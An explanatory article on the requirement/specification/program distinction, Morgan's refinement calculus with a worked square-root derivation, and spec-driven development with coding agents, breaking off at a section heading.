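# Requirements, formal refinement and code generated by language models from changing human intent

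## What is the difference between a requirement, a specification and a program?

Requirements engineering is the part of software engineering that deals with what people want a computer system to achieve and how to write it down so that someone can build it. It became a separate research field in the 1990s, but van Lamsweerde's *From Worlds to Machines* traces its motivation to the 1970s, when engineers were already blaming poor requirements for late, over-budget and disappointing software.

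The field depends on distinguishing three kinds of text that people often confuse in everyday speech. A requirement is a condition that someone wants to hold in the world outside the computer, for example that nobody enters a zoo without paying. A specification describes how a program must behave at its boundary with the world, precisely enough to build the program from it. For example, the program must unlock the barrier within a quarter of a second of a coin going in. A specification is formal when a machine can check it. A program is the text that the computer executes.

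Software projects have traditionally moved from requirement to specification to program in separate steps, often with different people responsible for each. Language models have made it easy to skip the specification. A language model is a program, trained on very large amounts of text and code, that produces text in response to a request, called a prompt. A coding agent is a language model that reads, edits and runs code over many steps with little supervision. Either can turn a plain-language request directly into running code.

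### The world and the machine

The computer scientists Michael Jackson and Pamela Zave worked out the standard account of these distinctions in a series of papers between 1992 and 2000. Zave recalls that they felt unable to write meaningful specifications until they better understood basic matters such as who controls an event.

The distinction between a requirement, a specification and a program starts from a division between the machine and the world. The machine is a general-purpose computer together with the software to be written for it. The world, also called the environment, is the part of reality that the machine will affect and in which people will judge the results. For a lift controller, the world includes the shaft, the motor, the doors, the buttons and the passengers.

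The machine and the world interact only through what they share. In *The meaning of requirements*, Jackson (1997) gives the example of switching on a lift motor, which is a single event in both the machine and the world. A passenger giving up waiting and walking off is an event only in the world, and the position of the computer's disk heads is a state only of the machine. Each shared event is controlled by one side or the other. The machine turns the motor on, while the world trips the sensor that shows the car has reached a floor.

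Most requirements concern things the machine does not sense or control directly. People want the lift car to arrive, but the machine can only move it by relying on facts about the world, such as that the car starts to rise within 0.2 seconds once the motor is on with its polarity set upwards. If no such chain of causes links the machine to what people want, no program can meet the requirement. Jackson imagines a customer who wants the lift to cancel a request if the passenger who made it gets out early. Ordinary lift equipment cannot tell one passenger from another, so somebody would have to change the equipment first.

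Jackson and Zave sort statements about the world by grammatical mood. Indicative statements describe how the world is, or will be, whatever the machine does. Optative statements describe how someone wants the machine to make the world. For a lift, "the car cannot skip a floor" is indicative, and "the car comes when called" is optative. An indicative statement that a specification relies on is a domain assumption. The University of Waterloo's *Terminology*, a student glossary based on Zave and Jackson's 1997 paper, classes both requirements and specifications as optative, with the difference that a programmer must be able to implement a specification directly.

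### The criterion

A specification is good enough when it passes this test:

W, S ⊢ R

In the formula W, S ⊢ R, W stands for the domain assumptions, S for the specification and R for the requirement. Jackson writes E for the assumptions, and other authors write D. The comma means "together with" and ⊢ means "entails", so R follows from W and S by logic alone. If W describes the world correctly and the installed machine behaves as S specifies, the requirement will hold.

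Jackson insists on entailment here and rejects the weaker-looking "if W and S, then R", because an if-then sentence could itself be another claim about the world that someone would have to check. Entailment requires R to follow from W and S by logic alone, so every factual claim has to be listed in W, where a person who knows lifts or zoos can dispute it.

S must also meet three conditions. It may mention only shared phenomena, constrain only events that the machine controls, and refer only to the past and present. The third condition ensures that what the machine must do at any moment never depends on future events.

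An argument of the same form connects the specification to the code. If C describes the computer and P is the program, then P is correct when C, P ⊢ S. One way to produce such a program is refinement, which replaces a description with another that keeps all its guarantees and may add more. Together, the two entailments form a complete argument from the code to what the customer wanted, and W is the only part of that argument that depends on the outside world.

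Not everybody distinguishes R from S. Easterbrook (2004), in *What are requirements?*, notes that many textbooks, and the IEEE's 1998 standard on the subject, treat the requirements as whatever the specification contains. That works fairly well except when a system meets its specification exactly and people are still unhappy with it.

### The zoo turnstile

*Deriving Specifications from Requirements* (Jackson and Zave, 1995) works through one small example in full, in which five kinds of event are relevant. A zoo has chosen a turnstile with a coin slot, a rotating barrier and an electrical lock, and needs software to control it. A visitor pushes the barrier to a middle position, then it keeps turning by itself and nudges the visitor inside.

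| Event | What happens | Shared with the machine? | Controlled by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coin | A visitor inserts a valid coin | Yes | World |
| Push | A visitor pushes the barrier to its middle position | Yes | World |
| Enter | The barrier comes fully home and the visitor is in the zoo | No | World |
| Lock | The turnstile receives a locking signal | Yes | Machine |
| Unlock | The turnstile receives an unlocking signal | Yes | Machine |

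Write *coins*, *pushes* and *entries* for the number of each event so far. The zoo has two requirements:

- R1: at all times, entries ≤ coins. Nobody gets in without paying. (Payments need not alternate with entries, because a teacher may want to pay for a whole class at once.)
- R2: whenever entries < coins, the machine does not prevent another entry. Those who have paid can get in.

R2 is already weaker than "anyone who pays gets in". No machine could guarantee that, because a police cordon or a slow queue could stop a paying visitor.

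R1 looks precise enough to program, yet it is not a specification. It mentions Enter, which the machine cannot detect. And there are only two ways to keep it true, compelling people to insert coins or stopping them from entering. The machine can do nothing about coins, so it has to stop people, and for that it needs some facts about the turnstile:

- W1: Push and Enter alternate, starting with Push.
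- W2: provided that Unlock and Lock signals alternate, starting with Unlock, a Push can happen only after an Unlock and before the next Lock.
- W3: at least 750 milliseconds pass between a Push and the Enter that follows, and at least 10 more before the next Push.

W2 has a careful proviso. Jackson and Zave do not know what the mechanism does if it receives two Lock signals running. It might ignore the second, or jam. They decline to guess, and write a specification that keeps the machine out of that situation:

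- S1: Unlock and Lock alternate, starting with Unlock.
- S2: if the barrier is locked and pushes = coins, do not unlock it.
- S3: if the barrier is unlocked and pushes < coins, do not lock it.
- S4: if the barrier is locked and pushes < coins, unlock it within 250 milliseconds.
- S5: if the barrier is unlocked and pushes = coins, lock it in under 760 milliseconds.

Suppose a teacher inserts three coins. The machine unlocks the barrier within a quarter of a second and has to leave it unlocked while the first two children go through. The third push uses up the credit, and the machine then has up to 760 milliseconds to lock the barrier. If another coin is inserted during that time, the machine can leave the barrier unlocked, which is smoother than locking it after every visitor.

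This guarantees R1 because each entry has its own earlier push (W1), so entries never exceed pushes, and pushes never exceed coins. Pushes could exceed coins only if a push happened when the two were equal. If the barrier is locked at such a moment, S2 keeps it locked and W2 makes a push impossible until there is another coin. If it is unlocked, the push that used the last credit must have only just happened, because S2 forbids unlocking without credit. By W3 the next push comes at least 760 milliseconds after that one, and by S5 the barrier locks before then.

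The machine therefore has to enforce pushes ≤ coins, a stronger condition than the zoo asked for, because nothing can stop a visitor from entering once they have pushed the barrier.

R2 follows from S3 and S4, though less tidily. Jackson and Zave concede that their derivation is too informal to count as a proof and skips some subtleties about visitors who have pushed but not yet entered. Siegel's *Model of Jackson-Zave Turnstile Example* (2024) rewrites the case in Alloy, a modelling language with an automatic checker.

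A checker will not supply an assumption that nobody thought of. Godfrey, Berry and Trefler (2023), in *A reference model for requirements engineering*, teach a version of the example set in a public park. Their assumptions include a fence too tall to jump and too deep to burrow under, a power supply that never fails and a coin box that never fills up. Without the fence, the software would still meet its specification, but people could enter without paying. When the argument from W and S to R fails, Godfrey and colleagues suggest demanding more of the machine, assuming more about the world or weakening the requirement. Assuming more is legitimate only if the extra assumption is true or someone makes it true, for example by building the fence.

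### Warsaw, 1993

On 14 September 1993 a Lufthansa Airbus A320 landed at Warsaw in heavy rain, ran off the end of the runway and hit an embankment. One crew member and one passenger died. The official Polish report, which the University of Bielefeld (1996) reproduced, gives the conditions under which the aircraft's braking devices would work.

Reverse thrust needed a load of at least 6,300 kg on the shock-absorbing strut of each main landing gear. The ground spoilers, panels on the wings that reduce lift, needed either that load or wheels turning at more than 72 knots on both sides. The wheel brakes had a separate condition based on wheel speed. The crew could not override the lock on the spoilers and reversers.

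There is a good reason for such a lock, since reverse thrust in flight is extremely dangerous. In the notation of the turnstile, the reasoning for reverse thrust would go roughly like this:

- R: reverse thrust is available when the aircraft is on the runway, and at no other time.
- S: enable reverse thrust exactly when the switches on both main struts signal a load.
- W: the switches on both main struts signal a load exactly when the aircraft is on the runway.

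The assumptions about the world, W, and the specification, S, together entail the requirement, R, but at Warsaw W was false for nine seconds. The crew had added speed in case of windshear, they had a strong tailwind, and they banked right against the crosswind. The right gear touched down 770 metres along the 2,800-metre runway, but the left gear did not register contact until 1,525 metres. The spoilers and reversers began to work only then, and the wheel brakes followed about four seconds later. The aircraft was still doing 72 knots when it ran off the end. According to the official report, the aircraft was serviceable and the spoilers and reversers came into action once the left gear was down, so they appear to have met their specification.

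*Engineering Analysis of the Landing Sequence* (Leyman, 1996) shows how W failed. When the nose wheel came down, at an airspeed of 149 knots, the wings were still carrying 49.5 tonnes. Only 9.3 tonnes rested on the wheels, and loading both struts takes about 12.6 tonnes. Leyman estimates that even a landing with the wings level would have delayed the brakes by about four seconds.

The accident has become a standard classroom example, usually with the details slightly wrong. Easterbrook and Godfrey and colleagues say that reverse thrust depended on pulses from the wheels, which did not turn because the tyres were aquaplaning. According to the official report, it depended only on the struts. Wheel speed mattered for the spoilers and the brakes, and Leyman thinks aquaplaning made things a good deal worse. The false assumption about reverse thrust concerned weight rather than wheel speed, though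 the argument has the same form either way.

The crash cannot be blamed on a bad specification alone. The official report puts the crew's decisions first and treats the design of the braking system as a limit on what they could do. Leyman calculated that the aircraft would have stopped on the runway if the braking logic had triggered at once, if the crew had kept to the airline's limits for speed and tailwind, or if the tyres had gripped, and he declines to pick one cause. The official report doesn't record what the designers had in mind, so the W above is a reconstruction. Van Lamsweerde writes only that the accident "might have resulted" from a wrong assumption of this sort.

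Leyman's figures suggest that a fuller W would have included an assumption about approach speed. The logic worked for approaches up to 23 knots above the normal speed. Lufthansa's manual allowed 20, but this crew came in 29 knots over. The assumption about weight on the wheels was therefore partly an assumption about how pilots would fly. Van Lamsweerde uses the term "expectations" for assumptions that prescribe behaviour the machine cannot enforce. These need to be monitored more closely than assumptions based on the laws of physics.

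The available repairs were the ones Godfrey and colleagues list. The later A330 and A340 used a different S, in which one main gear and the nose gear were enough. Leyman understood from informal contacts that Lufthansa worked on W by advising crews to use less than full flap in extreme weather.

### Words for checking

Verification means checking that a program meets its specification, for example that the turnstile code never sends Unlock when pushes = coins. Validation means checking that the specification, or the program, is what people want, for example whether the zoo is happy for an unused credit to leave the barrier open overnight. The braking system at Warsaw could have passed any amount of verification without anyone questioning W, which is where the mistake was.

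Easterbrook argues that verification can be objective, and in principle automatic, if the specification is precise enough, whereas validation always requires someone to judge what the world is like. He also counts the argument from W and S to R as verification. That is reasonable, because the argument is a matter of logic once everyone has agreed on W, S and R. In practice, people make it by hand, if they make it at all.

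Specifications of smaller pieces of code use the terms precondition, postcondition and invariant. A precondition is what must hold before the code runs. For a square-root routine, the precondition is that the input is not negative. A postcondition is what the code then guarantees, which for the same routine is that the result squared equals the input to within a stated error. An invariant is a property that holds throughout a loop, or at all times in a system, as pushes ≤ coins does for the turnstile.

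A test is a partial specification because it defines a program's behaviour only for the case it tries. The test "the square root of 9 is 3" is correct, but a routine that always returns 3 would pass it.

### Two ways for a requirement to fall short

"Members and visitors over 65 enter free" is ambiguous because it has two readings that require different behaviour. A member aged 30 enters free under one and pays under the other. "Each coin admits one visitor" has only one sensible reading, but it is underspecified because it leaves some behaviour undefined, such as what happens when someone pays and then walks away before entering.

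We can resolve an ambiguity by choosing one of the existing readings, but underspecification requires a new decision. Jackson and Zave's S3 reflects one such decision for the zoo. The barrier stays open until somebody uses the credit, so if a visitor pays and leaves without entering, the next person gets in on that visitor's coin, though a manager might well have preferred a time limit.

Even careful official prose can be ambiguous or incomplete. In *Airbus A320 Braking as Predicate-Action Diagrams*, Ladkin translated the flight manual's description of the A320's brakes into a formal notation and found both ambiguities and gaps.

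Both faults are present in a request from the moment somebody writes it. A requirement change comes later. It is a difference between what someone asked for and what they want now, such as when the zoo introduces season tickets. If the new software reads season tickets but no longer opens for coins, that is a regression, meaning behaviour that worked before a change and fails after it. Requirement changes are normal. Easterbrook observes that a user who sees an early prototype will usually think of new things to want. Her intent, which is what she actually wants, always includes things she has not said and some she has yet to work out.

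A prompt to a language model usually states R, or part of it. For example, the zoo's manager might type "write the control software for our turnstile so that nobody gets in without paying". This states R1 but not R2, so a program that never unlocks the barrier would satisfy everything the manager asked for. The prompt also leaves out W and S, so the model has to supply them, explicitly or implicitly.

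A coding agent can fill in some of this from general knowledge, since most people assume, and most texts about turnstiles imply, that paying visitors should get in. The 760 milliseconds, however, come from the hydraulic damping in one particular product, and Jackson and Zave found them by investigating the mechanism. The agent might find the same figure if the manufacturer's manual is among its files. Otherwise it will have to pick a number, and if it then tests its code against a simulated barrier it wrote, the simulation will contain the same number.

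## How does formal refinement get from a specification to a correct program?

In formal refinement, a developer starts from a precise specification and replaces it piece by piece with more detailed descriptions until only code remains. The developer must prove that each replacement keeps the earlier guarantees, so the proof grows along with the program. The result is a proof of C, P ⊢ S, the entailment that connects the code to the specification.

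### From advice to a calculus

Stepwise refinement began as advice to programmers. In *Program Development by Stepwise Refinement* (1978), first published in 1971, the computer scientist Niklaus Wirth treats programming as a series of design decisions in which the programmer breaks tasks into subtasks and data into data structures. Edsger Dijkstra, the other main developer of the method, also wanted to use it to prove programs correct. If each step visibly preserved correctness, the final program would be correct by construction.

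Real refinement steps, such as swapping one data structure for another or reorganising a loop, are often too big to judge by eye. Ralph-Johan Back addressed this problem in a 1978 doctoral thesis, *On the correctness of refinement steps in program development*, and revised the work as *Correctness Preserving Program Refinements* (1980). Back defined refinement as a mathematical relation between two program texts, so that a developer could prove each step in a formal logic.

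In the 1980s Carroll Morgan at Oxford and Joe Morris at Glasgow independently extended Back's work in much the same way. The result is the refinement calculus, a notation and set of rules for deriving programs from specifications. *On the Refinement Calculus* (Morgan, Robinson and Gardiner, 1988) collects the Oxford papers, and Morgan's textbook, *Programming from Specifications*, followed in 1990. The versions of the calculus differ in detail, and the account below follows Morgan's.

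### Weakest preconditions

The calculus is based on the weakest precondition, which Dijkstra introduced in the mid-1970s. For a program P and a postcondition Q, the weakest precondition wp(P, Q) describes exactly those starting states from which P is certain to finish with Q true. It is the weakest such condition because it rules out no starting state unnecessarily.

For most programs anyone can calculate it by rule. Cavalcanti, Sampaio and Woodcock, in *Refinement*, give the rules for a small language of Dijkstra's, of which these are the main ones (∧ means "and", ¬ means "not" and ⇒ means "implies"):

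| Program | wp(program, Q) |
|---|---|
| skip (do nothing) | Q |
| abort (anything may happen, including never finishing) | false |
| x := e (give x the value of e) | Q with e in place of x |
| P₁; P₂ (do P₁, then P₂) | wp(P₁, wp(P₂, Q)) |
| if B then P₁ else P₂ | (B ⇒ wp(P₁, Q)) ∧ (¬B ⇒ wp(P₂, Q)) |

The calculation runs backwards from the end of the program. Suppose the program is x := x − 1; y := 2x, and y must be at least 10 at the end. Before the last assignment, 2x must be at least 10, so x must be at least 5. Before the first assignment, x − 1 must be at least 5, so x must be at least 6. The weakest precondition is therefore x ≥ 6.

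Loops are harder because nobody knows in advance how many times a loop will repeat. Back used a logic with infinitely long formulas to say that a loop finishes correctly after no passes, or after one, or after two, and so on. In practice, developers avoid these formulas by using an invariant, as the square-root example below shows.

### Specifications that count as programs

Morgan's main addition to Dijkstra's language is the specification statement:

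w:[pre, post]

The statement w:[pre, post] means that if pre is true at the start, the program must finish with post true and change only the variables in the list w, called the frame. Inside post, a variable with a subscript zero stands for its value at the start, so x:[x > 0, x = x₀ − 1] means "reduce x by one, provided that it is positive". If x is not positive at the start, the statement does not restrict what the program does.

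A specification statement has a weakest precondition, just as code does. When post mentions no starting values, it is:

wp(w:[pre, post], Q) = pre ∧ (for all values of w, post ⇒ Q)

The first part is needed because the statement guarantees nothing unless pre holds. The second part is needed because the implementer may choose any final state that post allows, so Q must be true in all of them.

For x:[true, x = y], the formula gives Q with y in place of x. The assignment x := y has the same weakest precondition, so the two have the same meaning. If the frame also included y, as in x,y:[true, x = y], an implementer could also satisfy the specification by copying x into y or by setting both to 17.

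This is why one notation can express both specifications and code. Morgan treats a specification as a program too abstract for a computer to run, and compares development to solving an equation. Someone solving x² − x − 1 = 0 writes a series of equations and stops at one with a convenient form, such as x = (1 + √5)/2. Similarly, every stage of a refinement is a program with an exact meaning, even when it mixes code and specification. The developer can therefore check each step right after taking it, and never has to translate from a specification language into a programming language, which could introduce mistakes.

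### When does one program refine another?

The definition of refinement compares weakest preconditions:

S ⊑ T means that wp(S, Q) ⇒ wp(T, Q) for every postcondition Q.

If S ⊑ T, then T is certain to achieve whatever S is certain to achieve from the same starting state, so anyone who relied on S can use T instead. Meeting a specification is a special case of refinement, since "T meets the specification [pre, post]" means the same as [pre, post] ⊑ T.

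Morgan gives an example of refinement with two programs. The first halves x if x is divisible by 2 and divides it by 3 if x is divisible by 3. When x is 6 it may do either, and when x is 7 it may do anything. The second halves x if x is even, and otherwise divides it by 3 and drops the remainder, so it turns 6 into 3 and 7 into 2. The second program refines the first because it removes the choice when x is 6 and behaves predictably when x is 7.

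Back points out in *On the notion of correct refinement of programs* that the meaning of refinement depends on what counts as correct, because refinement preserves correctness. The definition above requires programs to finish. If correctness meant only that a program never finishes with a wrong answer, a program that ran for ever would refine every specification.

### The laws

A developer could check every step against the definition, but that would be slow. Morgan compares the laws of refinement to a table of integrals, which somebody proves once and engineers then use without repeating the proof. These are the main ones:

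| Law | In symbols | What the developer must prove |
|---|---|---|
| Weaken the precondition | w:[pre, post] ⊑ w:[pre′, post] | pre ⇒ pre′ |
| Strengthen the postcondition | w:[pre, post] ⊑ w:[pre, post′] | post′ ⇒ post, given that pre held at the start |
| Introduce an assignment | w:[pre, post] ⊑ w := e | pre ⇒ post, with e in place of w and w in place of w₀ |
| Introduce a sequence | w:[pre, post] ⊑ w:[pre, mid]; w:[mid, post] | Nothing, provided that mid and post mention no starting values |
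| Introduce a choice | w:[pre, post] ⊑ if B then w:[pre ∧ B, post] else w:[pre ∧ ¬B, post] | Nothing |
| Introduce a loop | w:[inv, inv ∧ ¬B] ⊑ while B do w:[inv ∧ B, inv ∧ 0 ≤ V < V₀] | Nothing at this step |

The conditions in the last column are proof obligations. A developer discharges an obligation by proving it.

Weakening a precondition makes the program work in more starting states, and strengthening a postcondition allows fewer final states. Cavalcanti and colleagues give the example of an operation that adds an element e to a set and reports "Okay", with the precondition that e is not already in the set. A developer may want the operation to handle duplicates too, by leaving the set unchanged and reporting "AlreadyMember". She first strengthens the postcondition to "either e was new, and the operation added it and reported Okay, or e was already there, and the operation changed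 nothing and reported AlreadyMember". This implies the original postcondition because the precondition still excludes duplicates. She can then weaken the precondition to true. The proof would fail if she reversed these steps, because the new postcondition doesn't imply the original one without the original precondition.

The assignment law allows an assignment to replace a specification when the assigned value makes the postcondition true. For example, replacing x:[true, x = x₀ + 1] with x := x + 1 requires proving that x + 1 = x + 1. The sequence law splits a specification in two at an intermediate condition, mid, and the choice law splits it into cases.

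To use the loop law, the developer has to supply an invariant and a variant. The invariant, inv, is a condition that every pass must preserve. The variant, V, is a whole number that gets smaller on every pass but never drops below zero, so the loop has to stop. V₀ is the value of V at the start of a pass. When the loop stops, the test B is false and the invariant is still true.

In the approach of Morgan and colleagues, introducing a loop requires no proof in itself, because other steps cover the necessary conditions. *Refinement Laws*, a list from the University of Southampton, states explicitly that the precondition must imply the invariant, and that the invariant together with a false loop test must imply the postcondition. Morgan and colleagues handle these two conditions with the laws for preconditions and postconditions. The specification of the loop's body then requires it to keep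 the invariant true and reduce the variant. If the developer has chosen a useless variant, the step is still valid, but no code will satisfy that specification.

Morgan calls a specification that no code can satisfy a miracle. The extreme case is [true, false], which requires a program to finish in a state where false is true. Developers usually write miracles by accident. Suppose a developer has to set x to 0 while changing only x, and decides that the last instruction will be x := y. The missing first part must then make y equal to 0 without changing y. This is impossible unless y was already 0, so the developer has to go back and change that decision.

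A specification is feasible if, whenever pre holds, some final values of w satisfy post. Morgan and colleagues leave this test out of the laws to keep them simple, and admit that developers may therefore take longer to notice an unproductive step. A developer who applies the laws correctly may waste time on such a step, but cannot end up with code that breaks the specification.

### Why small steps add up

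Refinement is transitive. If S₀ ⊑ S₁, S₁ ⊑ S₂ and so on up to Sₙ, then S₀ ⊑ Sₙ. So a developer who has checked that each version refines the one before it has proved that the final code, Sₙ, refines the original specification, S₀, without comparing the two directly.

Refinement also needs to be monotonic, which means that if S ⊑ T, then replacing S with T inside a larger program refines the larger program. A developer can therefore work on one fragment and ignore the rest, and two people can refine separate halves of a program and combine the results without further proof. Each proof obligation concerns only a small fragment, however large the program becomes.

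Some programming language features destroy monotonicity. Morgan's example is aliasing, where two names refer to the same variable. On their own, "x := 0; y := 1" and "y := 1; x := 0" do the same thing, so either should be able to replace the other. But if they are inside a procedure and the caller supplies y for x, the first becomes "y := 0; y := 1" and leaves y at 1, while the second becomes "y := 1; y := 0" and leaves y at 0. Morgan restores monotonicity by having procedures work on private copies of the values they receive.

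### Changing the data

The laws so far change what a program does with its variables, but a developer often needs to change the variables themselves. For example, a specification might use a set when the programming language has only lists. Data refinement replaces abstract data with data that the computer can store.

Cavalcanti and colleagues work through the case of adding an element to a set, leaving out the reports this time:

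s:[e ∉ s, s = s₀ ∪ {e}]

Here e ∉ s means that e is not in s, and s₀ ∪ {e} is the original set with e added. The developer wants to use a list t instead. The ordinary laws cannot compare an operation on s with an operation on t, because they concern different variables. The missing link is an abstraction function, which states what set each list stands for. In this case s = set(t), where set(t) contains whatever elements appear in t. Replacing s by set(t) throughout gives:

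t:[e ∉ set(t), set(t) = set(t₀) ∪ {e}]

This allows the new element to go anywhere in the list. The developer can now return to the ordinary laws and strengthen the postcondition to "t is t₀ with e at the end". To justify this step, the developer must prove that appending e to a list adds e, and only e, to the set of its elements.

The replacement is safe only if it makes no difference to the rest of the program. Morgan therefore refines data one module at a time. A module's variables are private, and other code can reach them only through certain operations. The developer has to convert all of those operations, and the starting value, with the same abstraction function. If one operation still treated t as a set while another depended on the order of the list, the proof would fail.

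### A complete derivation: the integer square root

Morgan and Ken Robinson derive a program for the whole-number square root, following an earlier development of Dijkstra's. Given a whole number n that is not negative, the program must find the largest whole number whose square is at most n. For n = 30 the answer is 5, because 5² is 25 and 6² is 36. With the answer in a variable called lo, the specification is:

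lo:[n ≥ 0, lo² ≤ n < (lo + 1)²]

The plan is to trap the answer between a lower bound, lo, and an upper bound, hi, and to halve the gap repeatedly until the two are neighbours. This is known as bisection. The invariant puts the plan into symbols:

Inv: 0 ≤ lo < hi and lo² ≤ n < hi²

The developer starts by introducing hi as a new local variable and strengthening the postcondition:

lo,hi:[n ≥ 0, Inv ∧ lo + 1 = hi]

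The new postcondition must imply the old one. It does, because Inv includes lo² ≤ n < hi² and hi equals lo + 1.

The sequence law, with Inv as the halfway condition, then splits the job into setting up the bounds and closing the gap:

lo,hi:[n ≥ 0, Inv]; lo,hi:[Inv, Inv ∧ lo + 1 = hi]

Initially, 0 is a safe lower bound and n + 1 a safe upper bound, so the developer introduces the assignment lo, hi := 0, n + 1, which sets both variables at once. The assignment law requires a proof that n ≥ 0 implies 0 ≤ 0 < n + 1 and 0² ≤ n < (n + 1)². The last inequality holds because (n + 1)² = n² + 2n + 1, which is greater than n when n ≥ 0, and the others are immediate.

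The part that closes the gap already has the shape that the loop law needs. The loop should continue while lo + 1 ≠ hi, and the gap hi − lo will serve as the variant. The law produces:

while lo + 1 ≠ hi do lo,hi:[Inv ∧ lo + 1 ≠ hi, Inv ∧ 0 ≤ hi − lo < hi₀ − lo₀]

Only the body is left. It has to bring the bounds closer together without losing the answer. The developer introduces another local variable, mid, and splits the body into choosing a value for mid strictly between the bounds and then moving one of the bounds to it:

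mid:[Inv ∧ lo + 1 ≠ hi, Inv ∧ lo < mid < hi];
lo,hi:[Inv ∧ lo < mid < hi, Inv ∧ 0 ≤ hi − lo < hi₀ − lo₀]

This postcondition mentions starting values, which the simple sequence law does not allow. The step is still sound because choosing mid does not change lo or hi, so lo₀ and hi₀ have the same values before and after it.

The developer introduces mid := (lo + hi) div 2, where div drops the remainder, and must then show that mid lies strictly between lo and hi. Since lo < hi and they are not neighbours, hi is at least lo + 2. Half the sum is therefore at least lo + 1 and at most hi − 1, and dropping the remainder cannot take it below lo + 1.

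Any other value strictly between the bounds would also have been correct. With mid := lo + 1, the program would try 1, 2, 3 and so on. For n = 1,000,000 that takes 1,001 passes, against about 20 for bisection. Both are valid refinements, because speed is not in the specification.

To move a bound, the developer uses the choice law with the test mid² ≤ n. If the test is true, lo := mid keeps the invariant, because mid² ≤ n is exactly what it requires of a lower bound. If the test is false, then n < mid², and hi := mid keeps the invariant for the corresponding reason. Either way the gap shrinks, because mid lies strictly between the old bounds, and it stays above zero. Those are the last two obligations, and no specification statements remain:

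```
lo, hi := 0, n + 1;
while lo + 1 ≠ hi do
    mid := (lo + hi) div 2;
    if mid² ≤ n then lo := mid
    else hi := mid
```

For n = 30 the program runs as follows:

| lo | hi | Gap | mid | mid² | What happens next |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 31 | 31 | 15 | 225 | Too big, so hi becomes 15 |
| 0 | 15 | 15 | 7 | 49 | Too big, so hi becomes 7 |
| 0 | 7 | 7 | 3 | 9 | At most 30, so lo becomes 3 |
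| 3 | 7 | 4 | 5 | 25 | At most 30, so lo becomes 5 |
| 5 | 7 | 2 | 6 | 36 | Too big, so hi becomes 6 |
| 5 | 6 | 1 | – | – | The bounds are neighbours, so the answer is 5 |

Every row satisfies the invariant, and the gap shrinks from each row to the next. The trace is an example for one number, whereas the derivation covers every n from 0 upwards.

The obligations here are easy to prove, but checking them can expose a real error. Suppose the developer had started hi at n instead of n + 1, which looks reasonable because no whole number has a square root larger than itself. The obligation for the first assignment would then include n < n², which is false for 0 and 1, so the developer could not discharge it. A tester could try hundreds of values without noticing the error, because the program fails only for 1, where it returns 0, and for 0, where it never stops.

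The derivation took five proofs for five lines of code. Cavalcanti and colleagues warn that refining by hand involves so much copying and rewriting of formulas that mistakes are likely, and consider software tools essential for large systems. Morgan and Robinson want developers to keep the whole derivation, not just the final program. People will still make mistakes, and a record of what each step relied on lets someone correct one without introducing another.

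### What the guarantee covers

The square-root program is correct for every n ≥ 0 if the computer does arithmetic as the proof assumes, with whole numbers of unlimited size. Many programs use 32-bit integers, whose largest value is 2,147,483,647, and mid² exceeds that on the first pass once n reaches 92,681. The error would be in C, the description of the computer, and a developer could deal with it by adding an upper limit on n to the precondition.

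The guarantee is also relative to the initial specification. Suppose the customer wanted the square root rounded to the nearest whole number. The square root of 31 is about 5.57, so the customer expects 6, but the program returns 5. Every step of the derivation is still valid, because the mistake was in the specification and refinement preserved it in the code.

The calculus does not cover where that first specification came from. Back and von Wright (1997), in *Refinement Calculus*, describe program derivation as finding a program for a given precondition and postcondition. Dijkstra (1988), in *On the cruelty of really teaching computing science*, calls a program on its own "no more than half a conjecture". The other half is the specification, and the programmer's job is to turn the complete conjecture into a theorem. Dijkstra proposed teaching first-year students a programming language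 that nobody had implemented on campus, so that they could not fall back on testing.

According to egdaylight, who writes about the history of Dijkstra's work, Dijkstra called the step from an informal problem to a formal specification the "Pleasantness Problem" and took it less seriously than the step from specification to program. For the zoo, the Pleasantness Problem would include finding the figure of 760 milliseconds, which refinement can only carry into the code. If the figure later changes, the developer has to recheck every step that relied on it.

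At each refinement step, the developer must discharge any proof obligation attached to the law used. A language model that goes from a prompt to code in one step discharges no such obligations. A plain-language prompt has no weakest precondition, so it cannot appear on the left-hand side of ⊑. The model could still produce exactly the five lines above, and they would be just as correct as when Morgan and Robinson's method produced them. But it could also produce the version that starts hi at n, and generating the code in one step would give the user no reason to prefer one version to the other.

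Somebody could still write a formal specification after the code is generated and prove that the code meets it. Back and von Wright call this the correctness problem, to distinguish it from derivation. *Reading AI Model Compilation in MLIR Through the Lens of Formal Theories* (2026) mentions that researchers have also built Morgan's laws into a code generator that uses a language model. Both approaches need a formal specification of what the user wants.

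## Can plain language serve as the source from which programs are generated?

Most people who use coding agents describe what they want in English or another natural language and never write a formal specification. Many developers now argue that this is enough. They think a team should write and maintain a plain-language document as its source, and treat the code as a by-product that an agent can regenerate at any time. Programmers already treat processor instructions this way when they edit source code and have a compiler translate it.

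### Spec-driven development

Supporters of generating programs from plain language call the practice spec-driven development. They propose it as a way to fix the problems of vibe coding, in which a developer states an idea in a chat, looks at the resulting code and asks for changes. In *Spec-Driven Development as Prescribed and as Practiced*, Agarwal, Singhal and colleagues (2026) say the main drawback of vibe coding is that the intent stays in the chat session, where colleagues cannot review it and later agents cannot read it. They found 470,795 specification files in 73,030 public projects on GitHub, almost all of them first added in 2025 or later.

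GitHub's *Spec-driven development with AI* describes how its toolkit, Spec Kit, divides the work into four phases. First, the developer describes what to build and why, and the agent writes a detailed specification. Next, the developer names the technologies and constraints, and the agent writes a technical plan. The agent then breaks the plan into small tasks that it can test separately, and finally it writes the code. The developer checks the result of each phase before starting the next. GitHub's slogan is that "intent is the source of truth", a role that code used to have.

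Amazon's Kiro, a programming tool built around an agent, works in a similar way. Amazon's announcement, *Introducing Kiro*, gives the example of a developer who types "Add a review system for products". Kiro expands this into short descriptions of what users will want to do, such as filtering or rating reviews, and adds conditions the software must meet, written in a set of standard sentence patterns called EARS. A condition for the zoo's turnstile might read: "While the barrier is locked, when a visitor inserts a coin, the system shall unlock the barrier within 250 milliseconds." To change the software, the developer can add a line or two to the requirements file and have Kiro update the code to match.

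With both tools, the developer writes a short request and a model expands it into a longer document. GitHub warns that a prompt like "add photo sharing to my app" forces a model to guess potentially thousands of unstated requirements. With Spec Kit the model still guesses most of them, but it writes the guesses down in prose before writing any code. This helps as long as the developer reads the document closely and notices what is missing.

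*Spec-Driven Development* (Piskala, 2026) describes the most radical version, "spec-as-source", in which people edit the specification and never the code. Engineers in some fields already work this way, for example by generating certified code for embedded devices from models in Simulink, a graphical language for control systems. But unlike an English document, a Simulink model has a defined meaning that the generator must follow.

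### Software published without code

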